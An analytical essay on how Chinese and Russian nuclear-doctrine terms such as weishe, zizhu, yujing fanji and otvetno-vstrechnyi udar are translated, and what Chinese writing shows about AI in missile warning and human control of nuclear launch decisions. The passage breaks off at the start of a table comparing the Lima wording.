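| Kania | Rice | What a reader might infer about nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| (not quoted) | "Build a strong strategic weishe force system" | That the sentence is about nuclear forces |
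| "increase the proportion of new combat forces in new domains" | "increase the proportion of new domain and new quality combat forces" | Nothing |
| "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces" | "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces" | In Rice's version, that the strategic forces will be unmanned |
| "coordinate the construction and application of network information systems" | "coordinate the construction and use of network information systems" | That the networks carrying orders will be part of the same program |

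A reader of Kania's version will think of drones and computer networks, and probably not of nuclear weapons. Rice's version is more complete but easier to misread. "Strategic" often means "nuclear" in English, and most translators render *weishe* (威慑) as "deterrence", so a reader could take the sentence as a promise of a nuclear deterrent made up of machines that choose for themselves.

Rice is right to leave *weishe* untranslated, because in PLA writing the word covers forcing an opponent to act as well as discouraging him from acting. Strategic *weishe* has five domains: conventional, nuclear, space, information and "people's war", the mobilization of the population. A "strategic weishe force system" therefore includes nuclear missiles but is much larger than the nuclear force. Each clause in the sentence has its own verb and object, and nothing in the sentence makes the unmanned forces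 part of the deterrent. Some of them may well contribute to it, for instance by threatening a conventional strike.

The last clause comes closest to nuclear command, because Kania explains "network information systems" as C4ISR and the military networks connected with it. An order to the missile force might travel over such networks, but the clause is only about building and using them in a coordinated way. According to Kania, Xi then asked the PLA to "optimize" its joint command systems and to improve reconnaissance and early warning. The report thus treats command and early warning separately from the unmanned forces. Neither translation is wrong, but neither supports a claim that China plans to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons.

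### Chinese authors who expect machines to decide

Some Chinese officers do expect machines to make command decisions, at least on the conventional battlefield. Chen Hanghui, of the army command college in Nanjing, argued in 2016 that combat would eventually become too fast for the human brain, and that people would then have to leave most decisions to highly intelligent machines. He was writing a few days after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. According to Kania, that result started a debate in the PLA about the future of command. Later that year, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for progress in "intelligentized command decision-making". That phrase applies *zhinenghua* to decision-making itself, so a reader of the English can reasonably suspect that machines will make some of the decisions.

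More recent proposals are more technical. Researchers at a PLA laboratory for information systems have proposed command-and-control agents built on large language models, and a group with members from the army's engineering university and the National Defense University has described several such agents working together in nested loops. Kania reports that Chinese strategists think intelligent weapons could operate autonomously, following plans that software updates during the battle. She finds that the PLA has been pragmatic about human control. PLA writers ask which division of labor between humans and machines would win, and they have been less inclined than American and NATO officers to treat a human in the loop as an absolute requirement.

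I find it hard to dismiss this evidence, and anyone who says that *zhinenghua* merely means "better computers" is ignoring it.

 

The evidence is weaker on nuclear weapons. Chen was one officer writing in a newspaper, and the proposals for agents are research papers, one of which is called a "conception" in its title. An agent that drafts three plans for a general to choose from would fit the description as well as one that issues orders. Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, predicted in 2016 that the highest form of intelligence would be a mixture of human and machine intelligence. Such a mixture could leave the final decision to either the human or the machine.

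China's leaders have also stored nuclear warheads in a distant depot to keep them under their own control, although Cunningham notes that this makes them harder to use after a surprise attack. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania 2019) treats AI in Chinese nuclear command as a potential future use. Leaders who won't trust a brigade with its own warheads seem unlikely to trust a program with the decision to fire them. They would face more pressure to do so if they adopted an early-warning counterstrike, which leaves only minutes to decide, and Chen's argument about speed would then apply to them too.

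### Zizhu and the weapons China offered to ban

*Zizhu* is the usual Chinese word for "autonomous" in discussions of robots and weapons. It is also common in Chinese industrial policy, where *zizhu chuangxin* means home-grown innovation and *zizhu kekong* describes technology that China makes itself and that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with. The literal translation of *zizhu kekong* is "autonomous and controllable". An English reader would picture a command system described this way as a machine that acts by itself within limits, but the phrase means that the system runs on Chinese chips and software. The Russian *avtonomnyi* can mislead in a similar way because it also describes self-contained bunkers. "Domestically produced" or "independent" is the right translation of *zizhu* when the passage is about suppliers, and "autonomous" is right when it is about what a machine does.

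The word *zizhu* also describes learning. Kania quotes a report that a command system exhibited in 2018 was capable of "learning independently". The Chinese was probably *zizhu xuexi*, which others would translate as "autonomous learning". The term means that the program improves from data without step-by-step instruction, and does not imply that it has authority over anyone.

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats had to define autonomy for an international audience, at United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Their position paper listed five characteristics, which *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* sets out in full:

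- lethality, meaning a payload large enough to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns autonomously from its environment and expands its own functions.

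Very few weapons would have all five characteristics. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself falls outside the definition if its operator can call it back or if it can tell a tank from a bus. The second characteristic is close to what ISO/IEC call "automatic", and the fifth resembles their much stricter term "autonomous", which describes a system that can change its own goal. Lawfare noted how narrow the definition was.

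On 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation's proposed ban would cover only the use of such weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants them prohibited, asked the delegation and learned that China did not support a ban on developing or producing them. On the day of the announcement, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

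This apparent hypocrisy, which CNAS calls strategic ambiguity, is at least partly a matter of vocabulary. In the contest, "fully autonomous" presumably meant that the drones would fly without an operator, whereas the weapons in the position paper also had to be unstoppable and indiscriminate. A swarm with a recall signal could therefore win the contest and remain legal under the ban. Newspaper readers who saw only that China wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons could not have known this.

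China (2022), a later working paper for the same talks, keeps the five characteristics but uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It allows for a second class of acceptable ones, which must be secure, reliable, manageable and lawful. The unacceptable class is still very small. A later submission, China (2025), cites earlier Chinese position papers on "military applications of artificial intelligence", the phrase that Chinese diplomats use abroad where officers at home would write *zhinenghua*.

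The definition would also exempt most of the nuclear systems that people worry about. The automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders apparently rejected would have launched its rockets unless someone stopped it, so it could be terminated, and it could not learn. Norland's altered decision aid, even in the version nobody can cancel, follows fixed rules about the number of warheads and the minutes remaining, so it could not learn either. China could put either system into service without breaking the ban it proposed in 2018.

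## Early-warning counterstrike and its Russian counterpart

*Yujing fanji* (预警反击), early-warning counterstrike, is the Chinese term for a nuclear response launched after warning of an attack but before impact. The nearest Russian term is *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, literally a retaliatory-meeting strike. English writers often use "launch on warning" for both. Readers then tend to assume that the missiles are always ready to fire and that a computer may fire them. The Chinese term implies neither, and the Russian term may not mean launch on warning.

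### Four characters

*Yu* (预) means beforehand and *jing* (警) means to warn. Together they form the everyday Chinese word for early warning, whether of missiles or earthquakes. *Fan* (反) means back or in return and *ji* (击) means to strike, so *fanji* means counterattack. No character in the term refers to machines or readiness, although Chinese has ordinary words for both.

A translator working character by character might render *jing* as "alert", which in English writing about nuclear weapons also means a state of readiness. PLA authors call that state *jiebei* (戒备). In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, Shou Xiaosong and his co-authors write that American and Russian nuclear forces remain in a state of high *jiebei*, ready for use at any time.

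The same book divides nuclear combat into strikes that are *xianfa zhiren* (先发制人), gaining the upper hand by moving first, and *fanji* that are *houfa zhiren* (后发制人), gaining it by moving second. A *fanji* therefore always answers something the enemy has done, but the word doesn't show whether that is a launch or an explosion. Putting *yujing* in front points to the launch, because an early warning has to come before the explosion.

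### The sentence on page 175

The Academy of Military Science published earlier editions in 1987 and 2001. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Policy Issues in the 2013 Edition* says that edition covers nuclear policy in much more detail than the 2001 one. *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calls the 2013 edition authoritative and says 35 military scholars were among its authors. However, the edition is not a statement of government policy.

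In the sections on nuclear struggle and on the Second Artillery, then China's missile force, Shou and his co-authors describe an early-warning counterstrike without using the compound *yujing fanji*. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist, translated the passage (p. 175) for the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015). In his translation, China can "quickly launch a nuclear missile retaliatory strike" after confirming that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it, and before the warheads have exploded or done any nuclear damage.

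The Chinese sentence attaches several conditions. It begins *tiaojian jubei qie biyao shi* (条件具备且必要时), "when the conditions are in place and it is necessary", which allows that they might not be. The enemy launch must be *queshi panming* (确实判明), "reliably established", which is stricter than receiving a warning. China must also have established that the missiles are nuclear.

The verb is *ke* (可), which can express ability or permission. Kulacki translated it as "can", which English readers will probably take as a claim about ability. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* went further, reporting that Chinese military planners "intend" to counter the American threat with early-warning systems that would permit launch on warning. Page 148 of the book partly supports this, listing strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities to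 build. But a plan to build sensors isn't a plan to launch on warning, so "intend" is an exaggeration.

Kulacki later met some of the authors and reported the conversation in *Chinese Military Strategy* (Kulacki 2017). They told him they had meant that launching on warning would not break China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, not that China was technically able to do it or that it would. "Would be permitted to" is therefore the safest translation of *ke*. "May" would be worse than "can", because "China may launch on warning" sounds like a forecast.

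The authors are the best witnesses to what they meant, and Kulacki says that they spent most of the meeting debating among themselves. They were also talking to an American, four years after publication, about a sentence that had alarmed Americans. They said they hadn't considered how foreign readers would take the book. Yet on page 173 they recommend *shidu mohu* (适度模糊), a moderate vagueness that leaves an opponent guessing about the scale and timing of a Chinese counterstrike. A foreign reader who can't tell from the book when China would fire has the uncertainty about timing that the authors want an opponent to have.

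### Protection before launch

The sentence on page 175 belongs to a passage on how nuclear forces can survive an attack. Two sentences earlier, Shou and his co-authors call for timely warning information so that commanders can have the forces take protective measures. They then recommend moving among several launch positions to keep the enemy from locating the missiles. Last, they present launching before impact as another way to avoid losses. "Early warning" in a Chinese text about nuclear weapons may therefore serve purposes other than triggering a launch.

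Elsewhere, the book usually assumes that China retaliates after being hit. According to page 172, China may use nuclear weapons only after an enemy has used them against it. The pages on the Second Artillery treat surviving a nuclear attack with the ability to hit back as the key to any counterstrike. These passages don't strictly contradict page 175, because an enemy's launch could count as "use". But an author describing a force that always fires before impact would have had little reason to write so much about survival.

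### Rapid response and strategic early warning

China's defense white papers, the government's public statements of military policy, have mentioned "rapid response" by nuclear forces since 2004. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar, writes in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Zhao 2015) that foreign analysts believed China planned to retaliate days or even a week after an attack. He points out that "rapid response" could mean shortening that delay or launching as soon as sensors detected an attack.

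In May 2015, a white paper stated for the first time that China sought to "improve strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. Zhao set out three readings. China might want a system like the American one, with satellites and radars that make launch on warning possible. It might want the sensors mainly for missile defense, which also requires tracking incoming missiles. Or "strategic early warning" might mean judging from an enemy's mobilization that war was coming, which depends on intelligence officers more than radars.

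The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* makes the third reading less likely. According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), the book defines strategic early warning (*zhanlüe yujing*, 战略预警) as the detection of ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, and treats quick reaction as critical to reducing losses and seizing the initiative in a counterattack. Missile defense remains a possible purpose, and Richter and Tom think it probably explains the PLA's interest in detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft.

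The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is a National Defense University book, not a revision of the 2013 book with the same title. The university had already published its own version in 1999. A difference between the 2013 and 2020 books may therefore reflect different authors and not a change of policy.

One such difference concerns readiness. Richter and Tom report that the 2020 text describes rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for "the late development of nuclear weapons". The phrase makes no sense in English, since developing weapons late doesn't require missiles on alert. The Chinese was probably *houfa*, the first half of *houfa zhiren*. *Hou* means late or after, and *fa* can mean to develop, launch or act. If so, the passage is about using nuclear weapons second, and the English understates it by turning a statement about missiles ready to fire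 back into a remark about the history of a weapons program.

### The Pentagon's annual reports

By its 2021 edition, the US Defense Department's annual report on China's armed forces was treating "early warning counterstrike" as the Chinese name for a launch-on-warning posture. The National Interest's *How China Could Mask Its Intent to Launch a Nuclear Attack* (2021) quotes the main passages. According to the department, China had held "exercises involving early warning of a nuclear strike and launch on warning responses" and had several large ground-based radars that "could support a missile early warning role". From this the department concluded that China probably planned to keep part of its nuclear force in a launch-on-warning posture.

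The exercises are the strongest evidence in the passage, because a force that rehearses a launch on warning is doing more than discussing whether its policy permits one. But readers have to trust the department's account of what the troops were practicing. The radars are easier to check, though a large outward-facing radar could also serve missile defense. By writing "probably planned," the department acknowledged that it was inferring Chinese intentions.

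According to Richter and Tom's summary, the December 2025 edition states that China uses several large radar stations and infrared satellites to detect incoming intercontinental missiles and enable a counterstrike before the first warheads detonate. In 2021 the department wrote that the radars "could support" early warning, and four years later it wrote that China was using them for it. With both satellites and radars, China could require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it acted, as the United States does. Richter and Tom doubt that China has such a rule.

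The words "enable a counterstrike" still describe a purpose, which a photograph of a radar can't show. Nor can the purpose of the missile silo fields that independent analysts found in western China in 2021 be read from images. Silos can't be moved, so their owner has a reason to fire before incoming warheads land. But a large number of silos also forces an attacker to use more warheads, which is useful even to a country that intends to wait until after they land.

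The National Interest's headline exaggerates what the department described, which was a response to an attack. The headline omits the word *fanji* (counterstrike) and presents an attack that China might disguise. The article contains nothing about China hiding its intentions. Its passage on mistaken identity concerns weapons that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the examples are American.

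### Three claims that readers merge

"China has adopted an early-warning counterstrike posture" can leave a reader believing three things, only one of which follows from the term.

| Claim | In the term? | Evidence in the Chinese books |
|---|---|---|
| China may launch before enemy warheads detonate | Yes | The 2013 authors permit it under conditions |
| China keeps its missiles on constant alert | No | The 2013 authors want readiness to follow the enemy's actions; the 2020 authors reportedly want land-based missiles on high alert |
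| Missiles can launch without a human decision | No | The 2013 authors reserve the decision, including its timing, for the Central Military Commission |

The first two claims are connected, since a missile that takes hours to prepare can't be launched before an incoming warhead arrives. But forces can be put on alert temporarily. Zhao suggested that China could at least refrain from launch on warning in peacetime and adopt it only in a serious crisis. When Kulacki wrote in 2017, China still stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and a Chinese engineer had told him that the missiles were not designed for continuous alert. In 2013 Shou and his co-authors advised China against raising the level of nuclear confrontation on its own initiative. The American reports and the 2020 textbook suggest that readiness has since increased, but the term *yujing fanji* does not show by how much.

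The 2013 text is unusually explicit on the third claim. It states that only the Central Military Commission may decide on any combat use of the Second Artillery's nuclear missiles, and that the Commission must settle the scale, timing and targets of a counterstrike. A launch ordered by a computer would violate this rule even if it took place at the right moment. Richter and Tom also think it unlikely that China would keep a system for "automated" retaliation, by which they mean retaliation without human involvement.

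Lack of time is a better reason to worry about the human role than anything in the vocabulary. Zhao estimated that Chinese leaders would have at most about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an incoming American missile. They would still make the decision, but they would depend on information from their sensors and staff.

### Does it fit no first use?

China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 text argues that launching on warning keeps this promise because the enemy has already fired. It calls no first use China's *yiguan* (一贯) policy, meaning consistent or long-standing. Kulacki translated this as "guiding", which loses the claim that the policy has not changed.

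The argument works only if "use" begins at launch. Its supporters could say that people normally judge a fight this way: a man who shoots back while the first bullet is in the air didn't start it. Kulacki reports that the answer is less obvious to Chinese policymakers than it probably seems to Americans, most of whom never believed the pledge. He treats the sentence on page 175 as one side of a debate within China's defense establishment. The book was written for that establishment and for the political leadership, who would already know that the legality of an early launch was in question.

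Zhao objects that China might fire without being sure that the missiles it had detected carried nuclear warheads, or that they were aimed at its nuclear forces rather than at other military sites nearby. Shou and his co-authors have their own reason to take this seriously, because they worry on page 171 that the United States could attack China's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. Their condition on page 175 wouldn't permit a nuclear response to such an attack before impact, but an infrared satellite detects only a rocket's heat and can't show whether its warhead is nuclear.

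A false alarm is an even harder problem for the paper's argument. Although China fires second if the warning is true, it fires first if the warning is false, whatever its leaders believe. If China waits for explosions before retaliating, it can keep its no-first-use pledge through restraint alone. Early-warning counterstrike also requires sensors that don't make mistakes, which makes the pledge somewhat weaker even if every Chinese leader is sincere.

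The Pentagon equates *yujing fanji* with launch on warning, which is accurate about timing. Even Kulacki, who disputes what Americans have inferred from the 2013 book, uses "launch on warning" for the option it discusses. But the English term misleads readers who assume it also implies American and Russian practices, such as keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes at all times. A translator can avoid this by writing "early-warning counterstrike" and explaining once that it means a launch after an attack is confirmed but before detonation.

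### A strike that meets the attack

In the term *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, *otvetno* comes from *otvet*, an answer, and *vstrechnyi* describes something coming the other way, such as an oncoming train. The term therefore means a strike that answers an attack and meets it on its way. This suggests launch on warning, and many English texts translate it that way. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's reference book, describes "the counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Both English names are probably attempts to translate the same Russian term.

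Gennady Khromov, who had worked on strategic programs at the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, disagreed with this account. He wrote corrections by hand in a copy of the book's Russian edition, distinguishing three kinds of strike by their timing.

| Russian term | Literal meaning | When the launch order goes out, according to Khromov | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyi udar* | Meeting strike | Before any enemy warhead lands | Launch on warning |
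| *Otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* | Retaliatory-meeting strike | After the first warheads explode on national territory, with the attack still under way | Launch on warning, launch under attack, counterstrike |
| *Otvetnyi udar* | Retaliatory strike | After the attack has landed | Retaliatory strike |

Khromov said that the first explosions were the definitive sign of an attack. Leaders would use the minutes between detection and impact to decide on a response and prepare the forces, but they could give the order only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. If he was right, the term "launch-on-warning strike" exaggerates Soviet readiness to fire on sensor data alone.

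The chapter in Podvig's book describes a different trigger. The supreme commander could issue the launch order once the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, normally after satellites had detected the launches and radars had confirmed them. Without the signal, the order couldn't go out. For a first strike, someone at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on the joint orders of the supreme commander and the defense minister. The two accounts differ on whether the system needed a signal or an explosion, but in both a person makes the decision.

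Soviet missile design gives Khromov some support. The retaliatory-meeting strike became a Soviet option late, as a result of a program begun in the early 1980s to harden missiles such as the R-36M2 against nuclear effects in flight. Khromov put the program's cost on a par with that of the hardened silos of the early 1970s. Missiles meant to launch before the first explosion need such protection much less. But designers might have hardened missiles anyway, in case a launch on warning came too late.

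Khromov's notes are good evidence because he was correcting a book in its margins and had no foreign audience to impress. But he was one official describing Soviet plans, and he died in 2007. Vladimir Putin has since described a response that looks more like launch on warning, in the interview where he said Russia's attackers would "simply perish". It is unclear whether Russia can now launch on warning.

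### The same strike in English and back in Russian

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, used the term "launch-on-warning strike" in the English version of a Russian article, *Stabilizing Decisions* (Dvorkin 2015). He lists it between a first strike and a retaliatory strike, and it is presumably the *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*. He defines it as an attempt to launch missiles "before they are destroyed". A missile in Siberia could meet that definition after the first warheads had fallen on Moscow, so his definition is compatible with Khromov's, even though the English name isn't. Dvorkin says that leaders can decide before enemy missiles land, but Khromov also placed the decision before impact. They may differ only on when the order goes out, which Dvorkin doesn't address separately.

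"Launch under attack" is closer to Khromov's meaning, but it can also mislead. romeosquared.eu (2021), a personal website, claims that Soviet leaders based their strategy "entirely" on launch under attack or on second strikes, and would respond only to a "confirmed" nuclear attack. It doesn't say what would confirm the attack, so an American reader could suppose that radar data would be enough. The site also argues that Stanislav Petrov did not save the world in 1983, because the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning strategy.

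That understates the danger. Podvig's book contains evidence that a confirmed warning could unlock the launch order, and Dvorkin writes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mostly on a retaliatory strike. By Khromov's account, the 1983 incident was less dangerous than its reputation suggests, but his account can't show what frightened leaders would have done in a crisis.

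"Counterstrike" is the vaguest of the English names because it covers any retaliatory strike, even one launched a week later. It is also the usual translation of the Chinese *fanji*. An English reader who compares a Russian "counterstrike" with a Chinese one may therefore be comparing a launch during the first explosions with a launch after a long wait.

Translation from English into Russian loses the link with doctrine. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig 2006) treats launch on warning as an option that both the United States and Russia had kept. In the Russian version, "launch on warning" becomes *zapusk po preduprezhdeniyu* (launch on warning), *udar po preduprezhdeniyu* (strike on warning) and once *zapusk po opoveshcheniyu* (launch on notification). The opening pages, which introduce the concept, never use the doctrinal term *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, so a Russian officer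 could read them without connecting the argument to the strike he had studied at the academy.

The Russian version also describes launch on warning as an *otvetnyi udar* that takes place before the attack destroys its targets. Khromov uses *otvetnyi udar* for a strike that comes afterward, so an English translator who relied on his definitions would reverse the timing. The Russian version may simply use the term as the general word for retaliation. Podvig's article and his book use the same English phrase, but it corresponds to different Russian words, so a search for one Russian term would miss part of the discussion.

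Podvig also discussed a political decision to stop relying on launch on warning, which a government could make alone and without announcing it. He thought the decision would reduce the risk of accidental war, but the technical ability to launch on warning would remain. An analyst counting radars, satellites and missiles would see no change.

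## Chinese studies of AI in missile warning and human control

Photographs of radars and silos can't show how China would judge a missile warning, so analysts read what Chinese engineers and scholars publish. Several have surveyed this literature, but readers of English usually see the surveys' conclusions and seldom learn how the analysts chose the texts.

### Saalman's 904 texts

Lora Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives*, a survey published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018 and still cited by later writers, drew on a "preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings" about AI and autonomy. Saalman found the work "relatively conservative". Most of the technical authors were looking for ways to improve existing military equipment. Few used dramatic phrases such as "singularity on the battlefield", and those who mentioned a singularity were usually describing American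 ideas.

The title refers to her best-known finding. In missile warning, a false negative is a real attack that the system misses, and a false positive is a false alarm. According to Richter and Tom, she found that Chinese authors worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. If so, the difference is important because a designer who fears missing an attack will set the alarm threshold low and accept more false alarms.

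In an interview later that year, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady 2018), Saalman described the fear of false negatives as the fear of not anticipating an attack and responding quickly enough, including the fear that a new foreign weapon would catch China off guard. This is broader than what a radar engineer means by a missed target. By her definition, an author who worries about American hypersonic gliders could count as worrying about false negatives without mentioning a sensor. She also said that Chinese military planners recognize the danger of a false positive, for example if someone feeds false information into their systems.

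### What a different search would find

Saalman's introduction names eight of the institutions that produced the 904 texts, but doesn't give her search terms or her reasons for excluding texts. The institutions include an academy of armored forces engineering and a laboratory for special fiber optics, so much of the collection probably has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The number 904 measures how widely she read, not how many Chinese authors have a view on missile warning.

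The choice of search words could change the result considerably, as a few possible ones show.

| Search term | What it would find | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| *Rengong zhineng* (人工智能), artificial intelligence | Papers that mention AI, including reviews of American programs | Papers on false alarms that use older methods of signal processing |
| *Zhinenghua* (智能化), intelligentization | Essays on future warfare | Engineers who name only the method they use |
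| *Xujing* (虚警), false alarm | Engineers trying to suppress false alarms | Strategists who write about *wupan* (误判), misjudgment |
| *Ren zai huilu* (人在回路), person in the loop | Authors who have adopted the American phrase | Authors who write *you ren kongzhi* (由人控制), controlled by people |

Richter and Tom cite two papers by researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy, a 2019 study of what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites and a 2020 review of ways to suppress them. Both titles contain *xujing*, and neither mentions AI. Someone who searched titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss both and might conclude that Chinese engineers neglect false alarms.

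The comparison with Americans has a similar weakness. Some of the contrast may be between professions, since engineers write about making sensors work and military analysts write about what happens when sensors fail. Saalman told Gady that the technical and strategic journals she surveyed contained relatively little about keeping a human in the loop. This is weak evidence in the case of the technical journals, since an engineer who has designed a better radar filter has no reason to discuss who may order a launch. The lack of discussion in the strategic journals is harder to explain. She found it encouraging, however, that a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that China hosts, called a human in the loop necessary.

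### Two sensors or one verdict

In April 2026, Richter and Tom, both students at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether China has a rule like the American one, under which two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack. They looked for signs of it in Chinese technical journals, textbooks and newspapers rather than counting texts.

The rule reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand and each miss one real attack in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm together on only one occasion in a million. But about two attacks in a hundred will go unconfirmed because at least one sensor misses them, which gives a planner who fears missed attacks a reason to dislike the rule.

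A data fusion program instead combines the measurements from all the sensors into one verdict, which can be more accurate than any single sensor's because random errors partly cancel out. If the satellite data strongly suggest a missile but the radar shows nothing, the attack is unconfirmed under the two-sensor rule. A fusion program might report an 85 percent probability of attack from the same data, and an officer who sees only this figure can't tell that the radar detected nothing. Richter and Tom point out that, with a few minutes left, he may prefer one confident verdict to two reports he has to compare.

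Richter and Tom cite several Chinese studies of fusion, including one by researchers at the PLA's missile test complex near Korla, in Xinjiang, who wanted to make the process faster and automate more of it. They describe these as studies of missile "detection", but the Chinese titles use *shibie* (识别), which means recognition. Recognition is working out what an object is after a sensor has detected it. In work on ballistic missiles this often means distinguishing a warhead from decoys, a problem that matters at least as much to missile defense as to a nuclear counterstrike. The papers therefore concern the assessment step, and they show that some PLA researchers want to improve it. They don't show whether the PLA has put the programs into service, who would receive the results, or what that person could do with them.

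Richter and Tom acknowledge that China could fuse its data and still have a two-sensor rule. They name evidence that would point to one, such as separate algorithms for each kind of sensor, fused results that serve only as advice, or more discussion by political leaders of false alarms. They found little of this. They conclude that China is not making a robust rule a priority and that nobody can judge the matter with high confidence. The article's summary contains the stronger claim that China "likely lacks" the safeguard.

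The cautious version is better. A rule about when leaders may order a launch is a procedure, and a secretive military is unlikely to publish it in a radar engineering journal. Americans know about their rule because American officials talk about it. Richter and Tom's most suggestive evidence concerns procedure. A director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But Richter and Tom don't identify the measures, which might have guarded against a mistaken launch or only against unauthorized logins.

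### The warning in *PLA Daily*

Richter and Tom also judge that China is unlikely to keep "automated retaliation systems", by which they mean systems that retaliate without a human decision. Their judgment therefore doesn't cover a system like Perimeter, in which, by most accounts, duty officers give the last order.

As evidence for this judgment, Richter and Tom cite the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 and an article of 20 July 2021 in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. The article's author gave false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to develop such systems. The 1983 case is presumably Stanislav Petrov's, and the 1980 case is probably the American one, in which a faulty computer chip produced signs of a Soviet attack. In both, people recognized the error. Richter and Tom do not quote the Chinese word behind "automated", which could be *zidong* (automatic),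 *zidonghua* (automation) or *zizhu* (autonomous). The examples make the meaning clear enough, since they support the argument only if the system would have had no person to recognize the error.

The newspaper article includes other concerns too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a survey from June 2025, cites a *PLA Daily* piece of the same date on the danger of data poisoning. An enemy who knows how an AI model weighs information could show it some things and hide others, leading it to a wrong conclusion. The same piece includes a warning that drone swarms could destroy China's means of retaliation in a first strike.

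The last point is in tension with the first. Officers who fear losing their missiles to a surprise attack have a reason to want faster retaliation, and it is fastest when no people are involved. The author evidently saw this and still opposed retaliation without human involvement.

The 2021 article is good evidence that the idea was familiar in the PLA and that an author could argue against it in the official newspaper, but it isn't evidence of policy. Chen Hanghui was also just one author in a newspaper when he wrote in 2016 that people would have to leave most battlefield decisions to machines. Readers who discount Chen because he didn't speak for the PLA have the same reason to discount the 2021 article.

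### Surveys that rest on the same texts

The European Leadership Network commissioned a survey on China by Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan, as well as Oleg Shakirov's survey of Russian writing. According to Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, the researchers presented their surveys at a workshop. At a second workshop, experts from all five long-established nuclear powers played through crisis scenarios in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command. The US State Department paid for the project.

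The network called these surveys bibliographies. A bibliographer chooses works that seem important and reports their arguments. This tells readers more than a count would, but not how typical the works are. Saltini concluded that all five states value AI for early detection and decision support and accept the phrase "humans-in-the-loop", but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

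Chinese authors covered in a 2025 Jamestown survey disagree about using AI in early warning. Supporters expect it to sort incoming data quickly and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Some also want it to draft possible responses. Skeptics argue that there is very little data on nuclear attacks for a model to learn from, so its output would be unreliable in a real attack.

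Richter and Tom write that "several" Chinese analysts believe AI can help distinguish real alarms from false ones, citing the 2025 survey and a 2022 journal article. The 2025 survey cites a 2021 journal article for the same point. Together, the two surveys cite only two journal articles for this view, though it may well be common in China.

Saalman (2026) returned to the subject in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, written for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. This time she combined official documents with academic, media and industry reports instead of counting texts. She cites optimists such as a scholar at Dalian Maritime University, who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely. But a specialist in cyberspace governance wrote in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would lead people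 to doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency.

She adds a caution that applies to every survey of this kind, including her own of 2018. Chinese academic writing on the subject draws heavily on Western work, and American systems feature prominently in it. A Chinese paper about AI in nuclear command may describe what the Pentagon is doing, but an analyst who finds it in a keyword search may count it as Chinese interest in doing the same. Western claims can also pass into Chinese writing and back into English. Yuan (2026), a paper on Chinese views of military AI, cites a report from the Federation of American Scientists for the statement that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into their command systems.

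Saalman also lists Chinese equipment thought to use AI, and puts radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N bomber under "decision making and situational awareness". "Decision making" here covers anything from sorting radar returns to advising a commander, so a radar's inclusion does not mean it is allowed to order a launch.

### The Lima sentence in Chinese and English

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 but issued no joint text, so their understanding on nuclear weapons is recorded only in what each government published afterward. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese report from Xinhua, the state news agency, words this as *ying weichi you renlei kongzhi he wuqi shiyong de jueding* (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定).

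| English phrase | Chinese phrase | What both leave open |
|---|---|---|
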